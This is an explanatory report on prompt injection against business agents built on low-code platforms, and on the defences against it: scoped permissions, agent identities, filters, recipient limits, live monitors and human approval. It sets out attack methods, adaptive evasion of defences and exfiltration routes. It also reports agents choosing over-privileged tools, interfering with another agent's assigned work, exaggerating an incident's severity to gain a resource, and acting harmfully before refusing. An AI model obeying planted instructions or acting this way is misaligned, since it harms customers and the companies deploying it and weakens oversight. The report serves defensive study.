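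The agent first reached the tool on 25 October, but WorkOS's monitoring did not detect this access. On 30 October the agent retrieved records in bulk. WorkOS noticed an unusual number of CRM queries that day, traced them to the tool and removed public access to it.

A specialist outside WorkOS was running this agent for hacking, so we can learn little from the case about how often an agent like the sales manager's would cause damage by accident. That kind of agent is more likely to make mistakes that look like ordinary office errors, such as sending one customer another's invoice, overwriting a delivery address or repeating a paid task all night.

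Accidents like these would be hard to count even if they were common. A customer who receives the wrong invoice complains, and the company sends the right one. Overspending shows up as a larger bill. The company can fix either problem without tracing it to an agent, and it has no reason to announce it.

### Why the record may be thin

Criminals may have had little reason to attack staff-built agents because other attacks are more reliable. A stolen token works until someone cancels it, and a flaw in an unpatched server gives predictable results. Prompt injection depends on how the model responds to a particular text, and the attacker usually cannot see how the company has set up its agent. This may change, as *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for such attacks on AI agents.

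People already plant text for AI systems when they expect to gain from it. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies that could bias what AI assistants recommend on subjects including health, finance and security. These prompts are meant to influence recommendations rather than steal data, but they rely on the same weakness and were found in real use.

Attacks on agents may also go unnoticed, partly because the logs often show only the employee whose access the agent uses. Markovic explains that data also travels directly between cloud services, so it never crosses the company network, where monitoring tools could inspect it. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, published by Office 365 for IT Pros, observes that administrators can retrieve records of what people and Copilot wrote to each other, but would hardly know what to search for.

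Even a company that discovers an attack may have no legal duty to report it, and publicity could cost it customers.

The small number of recorded incidents is fairly good evidence against a mass campaign but weak evidence against scattered thefts, which are easier to miss. The Drift attackers deleted records of their export jobs, yet investigators still found their queries in the logs and published an account within weeks. WorkOS spotted a bulk retrieval on the day it happened. Anyone who used agents to steal from hundreds of companies would probably have left similar signs, but a stranger who took a few dozen customer records from one wholesaler's agent might not have.

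Reports of "no known exploitation" also deserve more weight for flaws in a platform than for prompt injection into one company's agent, because the platform's vendor can search its own records. Someone at the wholesaler would have to suspect a malicious email to the order-enquiry agent before they could find it.

### Do security firms overstate the danger?

Office 365 for IT Pros expresses suspicion of security firms' reports because too many contain "overhyped text designed purely to enhance the credentials of the company". The publicity for AgentForger partly supports this. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, told SecurityWeek that "attackers no longer have to break in to steal your data", but the attack still depended on an employee's click. Vendors had also fixed most of the demonstrated flaws before the public heard of them, so alarming headlines often described attacks that no longer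 worked as demonstrated.

Vendors sometimes blame the researchers' settings for the problem. Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection in PipeLeak but called the way data got out "configuration-specific", and noted that customers could require a person to approve actions. Capsule replied that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, and that the default settings should be safe. Salesforce is right that approval could have stopped the leak, but this does little for customers who bought the agent to work unattended, and they are the most exposed.

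Bargury responds to doubts about the danger by saying that existing security controls "were never built to see it". If so, the absence of recorded attacks proves little. The argument is reasonable, but it could excuse a lack of evidence for almost any threat. It also fits poorly with Zenity's statement that an agent created through AgentForger would appear in a company's inventory. Better support for the security firms' position is that researchers again got data out of both Copilot Studio and Agentforce after the fixes.

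An Office 365 for IT Pros article treats Zenity's Copilot Studio findings as serious because Microsoft did, but says that stopping employees from building agents would be an overreaction.

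## Whose permissions does an agent use, and how can they be narrowed?

A company can let its staff keep building agents and still limit what a hijacked one can do. The CRM, mail system and document store each check which account a request comes from before releasing or changing anything. An agent can use the account of the person who built it, the account of the person using it, or its own. The choice of account largely determines how much a stranger could read or change by hijacking the agent through an email.

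### Acting as the builder

The order-enquiry agent runs every CRM search under the sales manager's name and with the manager's permissions, because the platform stores the connection the manager created by signing in.

If 200 employees can use such an agent, all 200 can query the CRM with the manager's access. The CRM cannot block any of them, because every request comes from an account that is allowed to see the data. The permissions in the CRM have not changed, so an administrator who reviews its list of users will see the sales manager but no sign of the 200 employees using that account.

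Some products require a shared login. A ChatGPT Workspace Agent in Slack must use one for all its apps because, OpenAI says, Slack cannot pause a run for each person to sign in. If the builder supplied a personal account, anyone who can use the agent in that channel may be able to act through that account. OpenAI suggests limiting such an agent to a trusted channel of company employees only.

Builders sometimes want an agent to use their own permissions when it answers other people, because that access makes the agent useful. Duffy (2026) wrote on Microsoft's support forum about wanting colleagues to get answers from ServiceNow through Duffy's own read-only access. Duffy complained that the official answer was wrong, and eventually learned from a co-worker to select "maker-provided credentials".

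The arrangement also makes the agent depend on the manager staying in the same job. If the manager changes roles, the agent may keep the old access, as in Markovic's example, but it will stop working if IT removes that access. If the manager leaves and IT closes the account, the stored login will eventually fail. Glean, which sells workplace search and agents, warns that unattended agents relying on a person's login can "fail silently" when it expires. Customers would then be writing to a mailbox that nobody answers, and the company would have a reason to keep a former employee's account open.

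### Acting as the user

An agent can instead ask each user to sign in. The CRM then checks that person's permissions, so a temporary worker with no CRM login gets nothing from it. Microsoft says that in Copilot Studio, the log records the action under the user's name, along with the agent's involvement. If the builder leaves, users keep their access, but somebody has to take over the agent's instructions.

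According to Salesforce, when a manager and a junior colleague ask the same Agentforce employee agent the same question, each sees only what their role permits. ServiceNow agents also work this way by default.

A planted instruction can do far more damage when an administrator runs the agent than when a trainee does, as Costello's test with support tickets showed. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* describes a remedy called role filtering. The builder lists the roles the agent may take on from its user, and the agent ignores any others the user has. A list without the administrator role should have limited the damage from Costello's ticket.

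The order-enquiry agent can't use this arrangement, because the customers who write to it have no CRM accounts.

### Acting under its own identity

The remaining option is to give the agent its own account. An administrator decides what the account may open, and the log records its actions under the agent's name. Glean's version also records which person or schedule started the run, which would help an investigator tell the agent's activity from the manager's. The permissions stay the same when the builder changes jobs, but someone else has to take responsibility for the agent.

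Salesforce uses this arrangement for service agents, which deal with a company's customers. ServiceNow calls the account an "AI user", and OpenAI recommends a service account for the same purpose in ChatGPT.

Giving an agent its own account doesn't make it safe to share, because the account has the same permissions whoever is asking. ServiceNow presents this as an advantage, since an agent with elevated roles can finish a task for a user who lacks them. But if IT copied the sales manager's permissions to the new account, every user would still get the manager's view of the CRM. The account needs narrow permissions, and the agent's tools have to check which user is making the request.

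### What Microsoft's agent identities change

Since July 2026, according to Microsoft, Copilot Studio has created an identity for every new agent in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and sign-ins. Most new agents still use a person's access, because they reach data through connectors, which usually run on a user's or a builder's login. Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* explains that the new identity improves oversight but does not change how an agent authenticates. An order-enquiry agent built today could have its own entry in Entra and still search the CRM with the sales manager's login.

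When a builder publishes an agent, Copilot Studio lists the connectors it uses in the entry that administrators see. The entry shows permission for every operation a connector offers if the builder added the whole connector, or only for the individual actions the builder picked. But the list leaves out custom connectors, MCP servers and direct web requests, so the request that the manager copied from the delivery firm's help pages would not appear.

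Administrators can also set conditions on an agent identity, such as requiring it to connect from a particular network. Microsoft currently enforces these conditions only when the agent runs in Teams, so they would not cover an agent that answers email. Agents that predate the change keep an older kind of registration, which lists no connectors. Agents made in Agent Builder, a simpler tool inside Microsoft's Copilot assistant, have no such identity.

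Microsoft says each agent identity can have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for the agent whom the security team can contact after an incident. Copilot Studio makes the agent's owner the sponsor. Microsoft also describes automated workflows that can update the sponsor or deactivate the agent when that person leaves.

Entra supports agents that use only their own permissions, and Microsoft recommends this for scheduled and background work. This setup would suit the order-enquiry agent better than the manager's login, provided someone keeps the agent's permissions narrow.

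### Narrowing the order-enquiry agent

Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. Suppose the sales manager can read 40,000 customer records of 12 fields each, or 480,000 values. An enquiry needs only three values from one customer's record, which are the order number, its status and the delivery date. With the manager's access, the agent can therefore read 160,000 times as much customer data as the job requires. Suppose also that the agent can email anyone and, because the manager added the whole CRM connector, can edit records as well as search them.

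The table adds one limit at a time and keeps the earlier ones.

| Limit added | Customer values within reach | What a successful injection could still do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 480,000 | Email out any customer's full record; change any record |
| Field: three of the twelve | 120,000 | Email out or change every customer's order number, status and delivery date |
| Record: only the verified sender's | 3 | Email out or change three values about one customer |
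| Action: read, not write | 3 | Email those three values to anyone; send false messages from the company's address |
| Recipient: only the address in the CRM | 3 | Send that customer a false reply |
| Time: access ends with each run | 3, for a few minutes | Send that customer a false reply |

Limiting the fields removes three-quarters of the values, including any information about credit limits or late payments in the other nine fields. Limiting the records has a much larger effect, cutting the remaining 120,000 values to three.

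The record limit depends on knowing who sent an email, but an attacker can forge the sender's address. If the agent trusts that address, a forged email will make it open the real customer's record. The recipient limit keeps the forger from seeing the reply, because the agent sends it to the address in the CRM. The forger could still make the agent send the real customer a false message, such as a request to pay into a different bank account, so the company might also restrict the reply to a fixed template.

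Ending an agent's access after each run does little against prompt injection, because the agent can leak data in seconds. It does protect against later use of a stolen login, like those taken in the Drift breach.

These figures cover only the CRM. The agent can also read the sales team's SharePoint folder, so even with every limit in the table applied, a customer might get it to include the discount schedule in an ordinary reply. To prevent this, the manager would have to give the agent access to only the delivery terms file instead of the whole folder.

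### Which limits the platforms offer

On Agentforce, the Salesforce administrator holds the main controls and can restrict which types of record, which fields and which individual records an account may see. Salesforce advises designing these controls specifically for the agent, "not as a byproduct of a human user's access needs". Ozil (2025), in *Secure Service Agents with Customer Verification*, says data is "always safe by default", meaning that someone must grant access before a service agent can use it. The protection then depends on how carefully that person grants access.

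Salesforce also supplies a ready-made way to verify customers in a chat. The agent asks for an email address, sends a code to it and checks the code the customer types in. If the codes match, the platform stores the customer's ID in a variable. A filter keeps private actions unavailable until the customer passes this check.

Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* shows how to use that ID in an order look-up. The platform passes the ID directly to the action, so neither the customer nor the model can alter it. The action uses it to find the customer, retrieves only that customer's orders and returns the one with the requested number. If the ID is missing, the action returns an error. Customers therefore can't retrieve someone else's order, however they word the request. Tenable's travel agent did not link records to the person requesting them in this way.

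In Copilot Studio, the builder can add individual actions instead of a whole connector and choose whose login each tool uses. Both the builder's and the user's logins are available by default. Administrators can block builders' logins for an environment, the part of the platform that holds a group of agents and their data. According to a Microsoft notice on the website of the IT company itelio, the general release date for this control is 25 August 2026, and it is off unless an administrator turns it on.

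Blocking immediately affects both existing and new agents, and Microsoft warns that agents started by a schedule or an event will fail. An administrator who turns on blocking to stop oversharing would therefore also disable the order-enquiry agent. Microsoft's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) describes a narrower check that may help. It would prevent builders from sharing agents that rely on the builders' own logins, and general release is planned for September.

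In ChatGPT Workspace Agents, administrators choose which apps and actions are available and can set company-wide restrictions on the inputs that agents send to them. A builder can add tighter limits for one agent, such as letting it read only one Google document. The builder describes the limit in plain language and reviews the rule that ChatGPT generates, so a sales manager could do this without help. However, such a rule can't hide nine of the twelve CRM fields, because it doesn't filter what the app returns. Hiding them requires changing permissions in the CRM, which a sales manager usually has no authority to do.

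ServiceNow's documentation warns that people often confuse who may start an agent with what the agent may do. Restricting the order-enquiry agent to the sales team would stop warehouse staff from starting it, but the agent could still read all 480,000 values.

### Permissions that are safe only apart

Reviewing permissions one at a time can miss a dangerous combination. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant on GitHub that can read public comments, read the user's private code and publish changes. Each permission is harmless on its own, but with all three, a planted comment can make the assistant publish the private code. The combination meets Willison's three conditions for data theft, even though an administrator may have approved each permission separately and for a good reason.

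Their proposal gives an agent a small set of permanent permissions and lets it borrow others for a limited time. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills slowly, and the agent's model can see the price of each option before choosing. The cost per minute is

cost = s × Σ(h × w)

where the sum runs over the borrowed permissions. The weight *w* reflects power, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings or other people's access. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent keeps asking for more. The multiplier *s* is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the agent has already held. If the combination has three parts, holding one makes everything 1.5 times as expensive and holding two makes it three times as expensive. The system refuses the last part at any price.

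An agent can't get around this rule by giving up a permission. Once it has read private data, the data stays in the text the model works from, so the system treats the agent as still having access to private data until the session ends and that text is gone.

In the paper's short simulation, an agent summarising public comments encounters a planted instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private repositories, but the charge rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute and its budget can't cover a ninth. The system also refuses its two attempts to publish. The ban on combining private access with publishing prevents the leak, while the budget only limits how much private code the agent can read. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and do not present them as an empirical result. The guarantees assume that the agent has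 no route around the system, such as a password stored inside one of its tools.

If applied strictly, the ban would rule out the order-enquiry agent, because it meets all three conditions. A rule based only on whether data is "sensitive" would treat a customer's own delivery date the same as the entire CRM. With narrower permissions, the agent still meets all three conditions, but the private data it can send out belongs to the person who will receive it. An administrator therefore needs to check how much each permission covers, as well as which kinds of permission the agent has.

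### Do models choose the smaller permission?

Without prompting, models often pick a more powerful tool than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced a test of 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool was enough. Parkinson and colleagues report its main result, that six of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases. The problem got worse after a tool failed temporarily, and general safety training did not reliably prevent it.

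*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models and added each tool's power and cost to its description. This reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. Irrelevant information in the same format did not help, so the models were responding to the content. Combining the added information with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool worked best, raising the share of tasks completed safely from 18.8% to 51.1%. Because almost half of the tasks were still not completed safely, the paper recommends the added information as a low-effort supplement to enforced limits, not a replacement for them.

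The simplest way for a low-code builder to apply this finding is to leave out the powerful tool. For example, an agent without a tool to edit the CRM cannot edit it after a search fails.

### Permitted but outside the task

Even a well-chosen permission can allow actions that nobody assigned to the agent. A sales manager may be able to look up a neighbour's orders but normally doesn't, because the job gives no reason to and a colleague might ask why. An agent using the manager's account has the same permission without these restraints.

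In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) studied this gap in simulations where two agents with separate assignments shared a system. In one simulation, each agent had to prepare a software release before a deadline. Each could technically cancel the other's work, but its instructions made it responsible only for its own. Nobody planted additional instructions.

Kanchi varied three things: whether the agents were competing for reward, whether the list of possible actions included interfering with the other agent, and whether that list stated what interference would gain. The permissions never changed, and the tool for interfering was always available. Each of the three models had 52 runs in each of the eight combinations. No agent interfered when the list left interference out. When agents were competing and the list included interference without stating the gain, GLM-5 interfered in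 6 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 20 and DeepSeek V3.2 in 3. When the list also stated the gain, those figures rose to 18, 52 and 48.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of 100 runs. The reasons they gave were mostly about harm and fairness and rarely about the limits of their assignment, so they might still overstep when doing so looked harmless.

Kanchi then tested two safeguards in a second simulation, where the agents handled security incidents. The first was ordinary software that blocked any action on the other agent's incident, and the second was a model that reviewed each action beforehand. Without either safeguard, the other agent missed a deadline it could have met in 15 of 40 runs with Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 40 with DeepSeek. The software check reduced both figures to zero, and the reviewing model left one missed deadline. In that run, an agent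 exaggerated the severity of its own incident to take a slot that both agents needed. Neither safeguard could have prevented this, because agents were allowed to set the severity of their own incidents.

The experiment rewarded agents for beating each other, which a wholesaler would have little reason to do, so its rates don't measure how often office agents overstep. But the exaggerated incident has a close business equivalent. If the order-enquiry agent is allowed to mark the sender's own order as urgent, a customer could talk it into doing so. The warehouse would then ship that order first, and other customers would wait longer, even though the agent had changed only the record it was allowed to change.

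Researchers disagree about how closely an agent's permissions can be matched to its task. Kanchi considers it unrealistic to issue new permissions for every assignment in a large organisation. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) finds it feasible because an agent receives its task as text, which software can use to work out the permissions needed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for developers to tie permissions to the current task instead of a lasting agent identity.

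When an agent answers strangers, part of the text describing its task comes from them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt could lead to a request for broader permissions than anyone intended. The order-enquiry agent can avoid this problem because it does the same job every time. An administrator can fix its three fields in advance, and only the customer's identity has to change between runs. A general-purpose assistant is much harder to restrict this way because nobody can predict its next task.

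### Tiresome approvals or opaque decisions

If nobody has set an agent's permissions in advance, a person or a program has to decide during the run what the agent may do. Michael and Roesner's review, *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that commercial products often ask the user for constant approvals or let a model decide. They tested the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, Claude Cowork and Codex. None of these is a low-code platform, but people who build agents on low-code platforms face a similar choice.

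In the May and June 2026 tests, ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. Under the "Needs approval" setting, Claude sometimes took an action without asking, such as drafting an email, and users could prevent this only by removing the tool. In ChatGPT's agent mode, the researchers could not set any permissions for the remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail freely.

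The 21 research proposals in the review were better in theory. Their aims were to spare users effort, state permissions precisely and enforce them with software that gives the same answer every time. None fully achieved all three, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. That ability would matter at the wholesaler, where a permission that was sensible during the January sale may be unnecessary by March.

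### The price of narrow permissions

The sales manager could build the original order-enquiry agent alone, but the version with narrower permissions means waiting for IT again. An administrator has to create the account and hide nine fields, and someone has to build a look-up that accepts only a verified customer.

Narrow permissions also make tasks fail. On ServiceNow, a run can fail because the user lacks permission for one attached tool, even if the run would not have used that tool. At the wholesaler, some customers will write from private addresses that are not in the CRM. If 30 of 200 enquiries a week arrive that way, the agent must refuse all 30, and an employee has to answer them.

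The manager will then want to widen the agent's access. An obvious request is to let it look up orders by number, no matter who is writing. If order numbers run in sequence, a stranger could guess them and collect other customers' delivery dates. This would undo the most valuable limit in the table. When a user's permissions are too low, ServiceNow's documentation offers the similarly tempting solution of running the agent as an AI user with higher permissions.

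Professionals also give in to the pressure to grant too much access. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that accounts in cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. People complain about a missing permission the same day, but excess access causes no visible trouble until someone misuses it.

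Their answer is to have the owner review the agent when it repeatedly requests the same permission, rather than granting the permission automatically, and to propose removing permissions that go unused. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging any such system by the attacks it stops, how often it refuses legitimate work, and how much effort it demands of users. At the wholesaler, a weekly count of refused enquiries would show whether updating customers' addresses in the CRM could solve most of the problem without giving the agent any more access.

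## How well do technical protections against prompt injection work?

Narrow permissions limit the damage a hijacked agent can do. Other protections are meant to prevent the hijacking or stop harmful actions before they happen. Developers can train models to ignore planted instructions and filter the text that models read. Platforms and their customers can restrict where an agent sends data, check its tool requests, ask a person to approve them, or prevent text from untrusted sources from influencing how the agent uses its tools.

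The newest models resist most injections in their developers' own tests, but an attacker can keep trying. Restrictions enforced by ordinary software are harder to bypass, though they cover only what someone thought to restrict.

### Models trained to resist injection

Developers publish safety test results for their models in reports called system cards. OpenAI's tests distinguish direct attacks, in which the user types the malicious instruction, from indirect ones, in which it arrives through a tool. In August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of direct attacks on the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks succeeded slightly less often against two cheaper or faster versions of the model, at 3.32% and 2.94%.

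*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October update on GPT-6 Sol gave scores of 99.99% for resisting direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones. About 2.9% of indirect attacks succeeded, roughly a quarter fewer than with GPT-5.6 Sol if the two tests are comparable.

How well a model resists prompt injection depends heavily on what it is doing. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June, Sol scored perfectly against injections arriving through connectors but only 0.910 for function calling, in which the model requests tools, according to the security company NeuralTrust. The gap was wider for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that all 200 injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. But when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

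Newer Anthropic models appear much more resistant. The security-testing company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute tried attacks in 19 scenarios. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the results, reports that a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview and about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6. In September 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external test of indirect injection.

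These tests did not use agents built on low-code platforms. An agent that starts when an email arrives may also differ importantly from the test set-ups, because it receives the stranger's text in the message that starts the run instead of in the result of a later tool call. Builders can choose only from the models their platform offers.

### Tests on workflow and CRM agents

The most relevant independent figures, from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), are less reassuring. The researchers, some of whom work for the AI security company Virtue AI, built working imitations of more than 50 systems, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and ServiceNow, and attacked agents that used them. Software then checked whether the attacks had caused the intended harm, such as sending confidential data to the attacker's account.

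An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to refine each attack against an agent running GPT-5.1. The researchers kept the attacks that worked and replayed them unchanged on eight other combinations of model and agent software. The table shows the share of indirect attacks that fully succeeded.

| Agent software and model | All 14 fields | Workflow | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 65.9% | 69.9% |
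| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 63.1% | 66.4% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 47.0% | 44.4% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 50.8% | 53.8% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 26.1% | 50.9% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 7.2% | 9.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 35.8% | 40.6% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 42.4% | 32.4% |

Most of these agents did worse on workflow and CRM tasks, the jobs that business users build agents for, than they did overall. Communication tools such as Gmail and Calendar were among the most vulnerable systems, while agents using payment and shopping systems were harder to redirect. GPT-OSS-120B's low rates may reflect limited ability rather than safety, since a weak model may fail at the attacker's task for the same reasons it fails at the user's.

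An agent's resistance to prompt injection also depends on the software around the model. When GPT-5.2 ran in OpenAI's toolkit, 63.1% of the workflow attacks succeeded, compared with 26.1% when it ran in OpenClaw. Builders therefore can't judge an agent's resistance from its model alone.

The figures probably overstate the risk from an email alone. In many of the tests, the attacker could also tamper with the descriptions of the agent's tools or its add-on skills, and these attacks generally worked better than text planted in the data the agent read. A stranger who writes to the order-enquiry agent controls only the email. The tests also used older models than those in the late-2026 system cards.

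Almost all the agents refused when the researchers asked directly for the harmful action, so a builder who tests an agent with one obviously malicious request will learn very little. Agents built with the OpenAI and Google toolkits often carried out a harmful action and then refused it, probably because they requested several tools at once. A refusal in the log therefore doesn't prove that the agent took no harmful action.

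### Why fixed tests flatter defences

Many developers have tested a defence by running a published set of attacks against it. This shows whether the defence stops those attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and change the attack. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere made this point in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). They adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Attack success rates had been near zero in the original tests of most of the 12.

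Later work largely supports them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that adaptive attacks have also defeated tools for spotting instructions hidden in data, and that attackers keep succeeding with little extra effort. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always be able to evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. Chen and colleagues replayed attacks tuned to GPT-5.1, so an attacker who adapted them to each agent could probably have done better.

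By contrast, the success rate of attacks on Mythos Preview was still near zero after 100 attempts. This doesn't refute the conjecture, which concerns attackers with no fixed limit on time or attempts, but it does suggest that training can make a successful attack take much more time and effort. An attacker who wants one wholesaler's customer list may give up sooner than a research team would.

### Filters and repeated attempts

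Copilot Studio's built-in filter, which checks incoming text for signs of an attack, stays on even if the company has not set up any optional protection, according to a walkthrough on jeffreyappel.nl. Microsoft (2025) announced that its built-in protection against indirect injection was generally available. It also introduced a display that shows builders whether an agent is protected, which it says increases their "sense of security". Microsoft gave no detection rate, so builders can't tell from the display how much security the protection provides.

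Even a very good filter can fail against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has probability *p* of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a filter stops 99% of attacks, *p* is 0.01 and the chance that all 300 attempts fail is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is therefore about 95%, and it reaches 50% after 69 attempts. If 2.9% of attacks succeed, as GPT-6 Sol's score implies, the attacker has a 95% chance after about 103 attempts.

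Treating repeated attacks as independent gives only an approximate success rate. The 17.8% success rate for one attempt against Opus 4.6 would imply a 98% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, but in Anthropic's test the rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with added safeguards. A likely reason is that 17.8% is an average across tasks, some of which resisted every attempt while others were easy to attack.

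Sending the same email 300 times may work little better than sending it once, because a filter that blocks it once will probably block it again. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Customers of the same platform may share a filter, so a message that gets through at one company has a good chance of getting through at others.

Rate limits reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make, but they don't make each attempt less likely to work. If the order-enquiry agent accepted three emails a day from each address, 300 attempts from one address would take 100 days. However, an attacker can use many addresses, and a low limit on the whole mailbox would also block customers.

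The extra time helps most if someone is monitoring for attacks. If the company investigates after ten blocked attempts, an attacker facing the 99% filter has had only about a 10% chance of getting through by then. Copilot Studio can log the injection attempts it detects, but someone has to respond to those logs to stop an attacker.

A company can also combine protections. If 1% of attacks pass the filter and the model follows 3% of those, only 0.03% succeed, and an attacker who tries 300 times has about a 9% chance of succeeding at least once, instead of 95% with the filter alone. This calculation assumes that the two protections fail independently, but they may not, because text that looks like an ordinary customer's request could get past both.

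Filters also block some genuine messages. If the wholesaler received 200 genuine enquiries a week and a filter blocked 1% of them, two customers a week would get no answer. Making the filter stricter would stop more attacks but also block more genuine enquiries.

### Limits on links and recipients

Limits on links and recipients are more predictable than filters because ordinary software can check an outgoing address against a list, and a planted instruction does not affect that check.

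It is hard to find every route by which data can leave an agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses 11 attacks on AI products and traces all of them partly to a failure to control where information could flow. In the attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, data left in the web address of an invisible image. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, required a person's approval for many commands that could contact unknown addresses, but not for a basic network-testing command, through which data got out.

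The public patches follow the same pattern. After Salesforce closed the route used in ForcedLeak, Zenity found others a year later.

A safer design blocks everything by default and permits only the few destinations the job requires. In 2025 Microsoft offered previews of two such controls for Copilot Studio. One lets administrators specify exactly which connectors are permitted, and the other restricts the network access of certain connectors, including the one for direct web requests. These controls would help with an agent that only needs to contact the delivery firm, but would help less with one that has to email customers at many different addresses.

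Restricting destinations also does nothing about harm without a leak, such as a changed delivery address.

### Live checks on tool use

A live check examines what the agent is about to do rather than the text that led to it. Before a Copilot Studio agent carries out its plan, the platform can send the plan to an outside monitor, such as Microsoft's Defender. According to jeffreyappel.nl, the monitor receives the user's message, the conversation so far, the tools the agent plans to use and their inputs, and the identities of the agent and user. If the monitor rejects the plan, the agent stops before using the tool, the user sees a notice, and Defender creates an alert for the security team.

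The main advantage is that the check happens before the agent runs a search or sends an email, so blocking that action prevents the harm. But administrators have to set up the check in three places, and if they leave out the connection to Microsoft 365, Defender still blocks suspicious actions but doesn't show the alerts. At the wholesaler, no employee would see the notice either, because an email started the run. The attack would fail, but the attacker could keep trying unnoticed.

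There are no public figures on how often this monitor catches an injection or blocks legitimate work. Some leaks also look identical to normal requests. For example, a request to look up order 5120 leaks data if someone other than the customer placed that order, but the monitor can't detect this without access to data on who placed it.

*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) proposes checking every tool request against a written policy and requiring a cryptographic signature, a code that proves who issued the request and that nobody has altered it. Departments can add restrictions to the company's policy but cannot loosen it. A policy could also allow an agent to export data only after another program has certified that the data is anonymous.

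Their system blocked every violation in 174 test cases without blocking any legitimate requests. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, and the researchers designed the cases themselves, so the result is better evidence that the mechanism works as intended than that it would stop real attackers. Customers also have to write the policy. If it allows the order-enquiry agent to search the whole CRM, a search prompted by a stranger will carry a valid signature and pass. The system supports nine frameworks and protocols that programmers use, which don't include Copilot Studio or Agentforce.

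### Human approval

A person who reads a request carefully can catch attacks that software misses. A sales manager would probably notice if a reply about one late chair contained 40 other customers' addresses, no matter how the attacker had worded the email. This protection works only if the manager still reads carefully after hundreds of normal replies.

The October 2026 study by Salerno and colleagues is the most detailed recent evidence on how people make these decisions. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They found that many practitioners skim requests or approve them by default. But about three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Two-thirds said they are less willing to approve a request that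 doesn't fit the task.

These habits are sensible, but a well-designed injection can avoid triggering them. The order-enquiry agent sends emails all day, so another email is neither unusual nor outside its task. Any warning sign will be in the recipient or the contents, which people who skim are likely to miss.

The number of requests wears people down. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a faster tool. Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that Claude Code's users approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are presumably legitimate, so the approvals are not necessarily careless, but people learn to stop looking when approving is nearly always the right answer. At 200 enquiries a week, the sales manager would approve about 10,000 replies a year, perhaps without ever seeing an attack.

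The study applies only partly to office staff. Its participants were experienced with software, mostly used agents to write code, and came largely through the researchers' contacts and online communities. Office workers may find a draft email to a customer easier to judge than programmers find an unfamiliar command, but they are less likely to recognise a suspicious web address or to know what a tool can do.

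The pressure to click through repeated requests probably affects both groups. In Yan's experiment, people outside the software industry also approved many actions they should have refused, though none of those actions came from planted instructions.

Fewer and clearer approval requests should help. Salerno and colleagues recommend making consequential actions easier to review, showing whether an action can be undone, and not treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. They also cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm steps during a task rather than all at once at the end. The wholesaler could send routine replies automatically and ask the manager only about those that mention more than one customer or include an attachment. Ordinary software would have to identify these replies, since a hijacked model might not.

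### Designs that keep untrusted text away from tools

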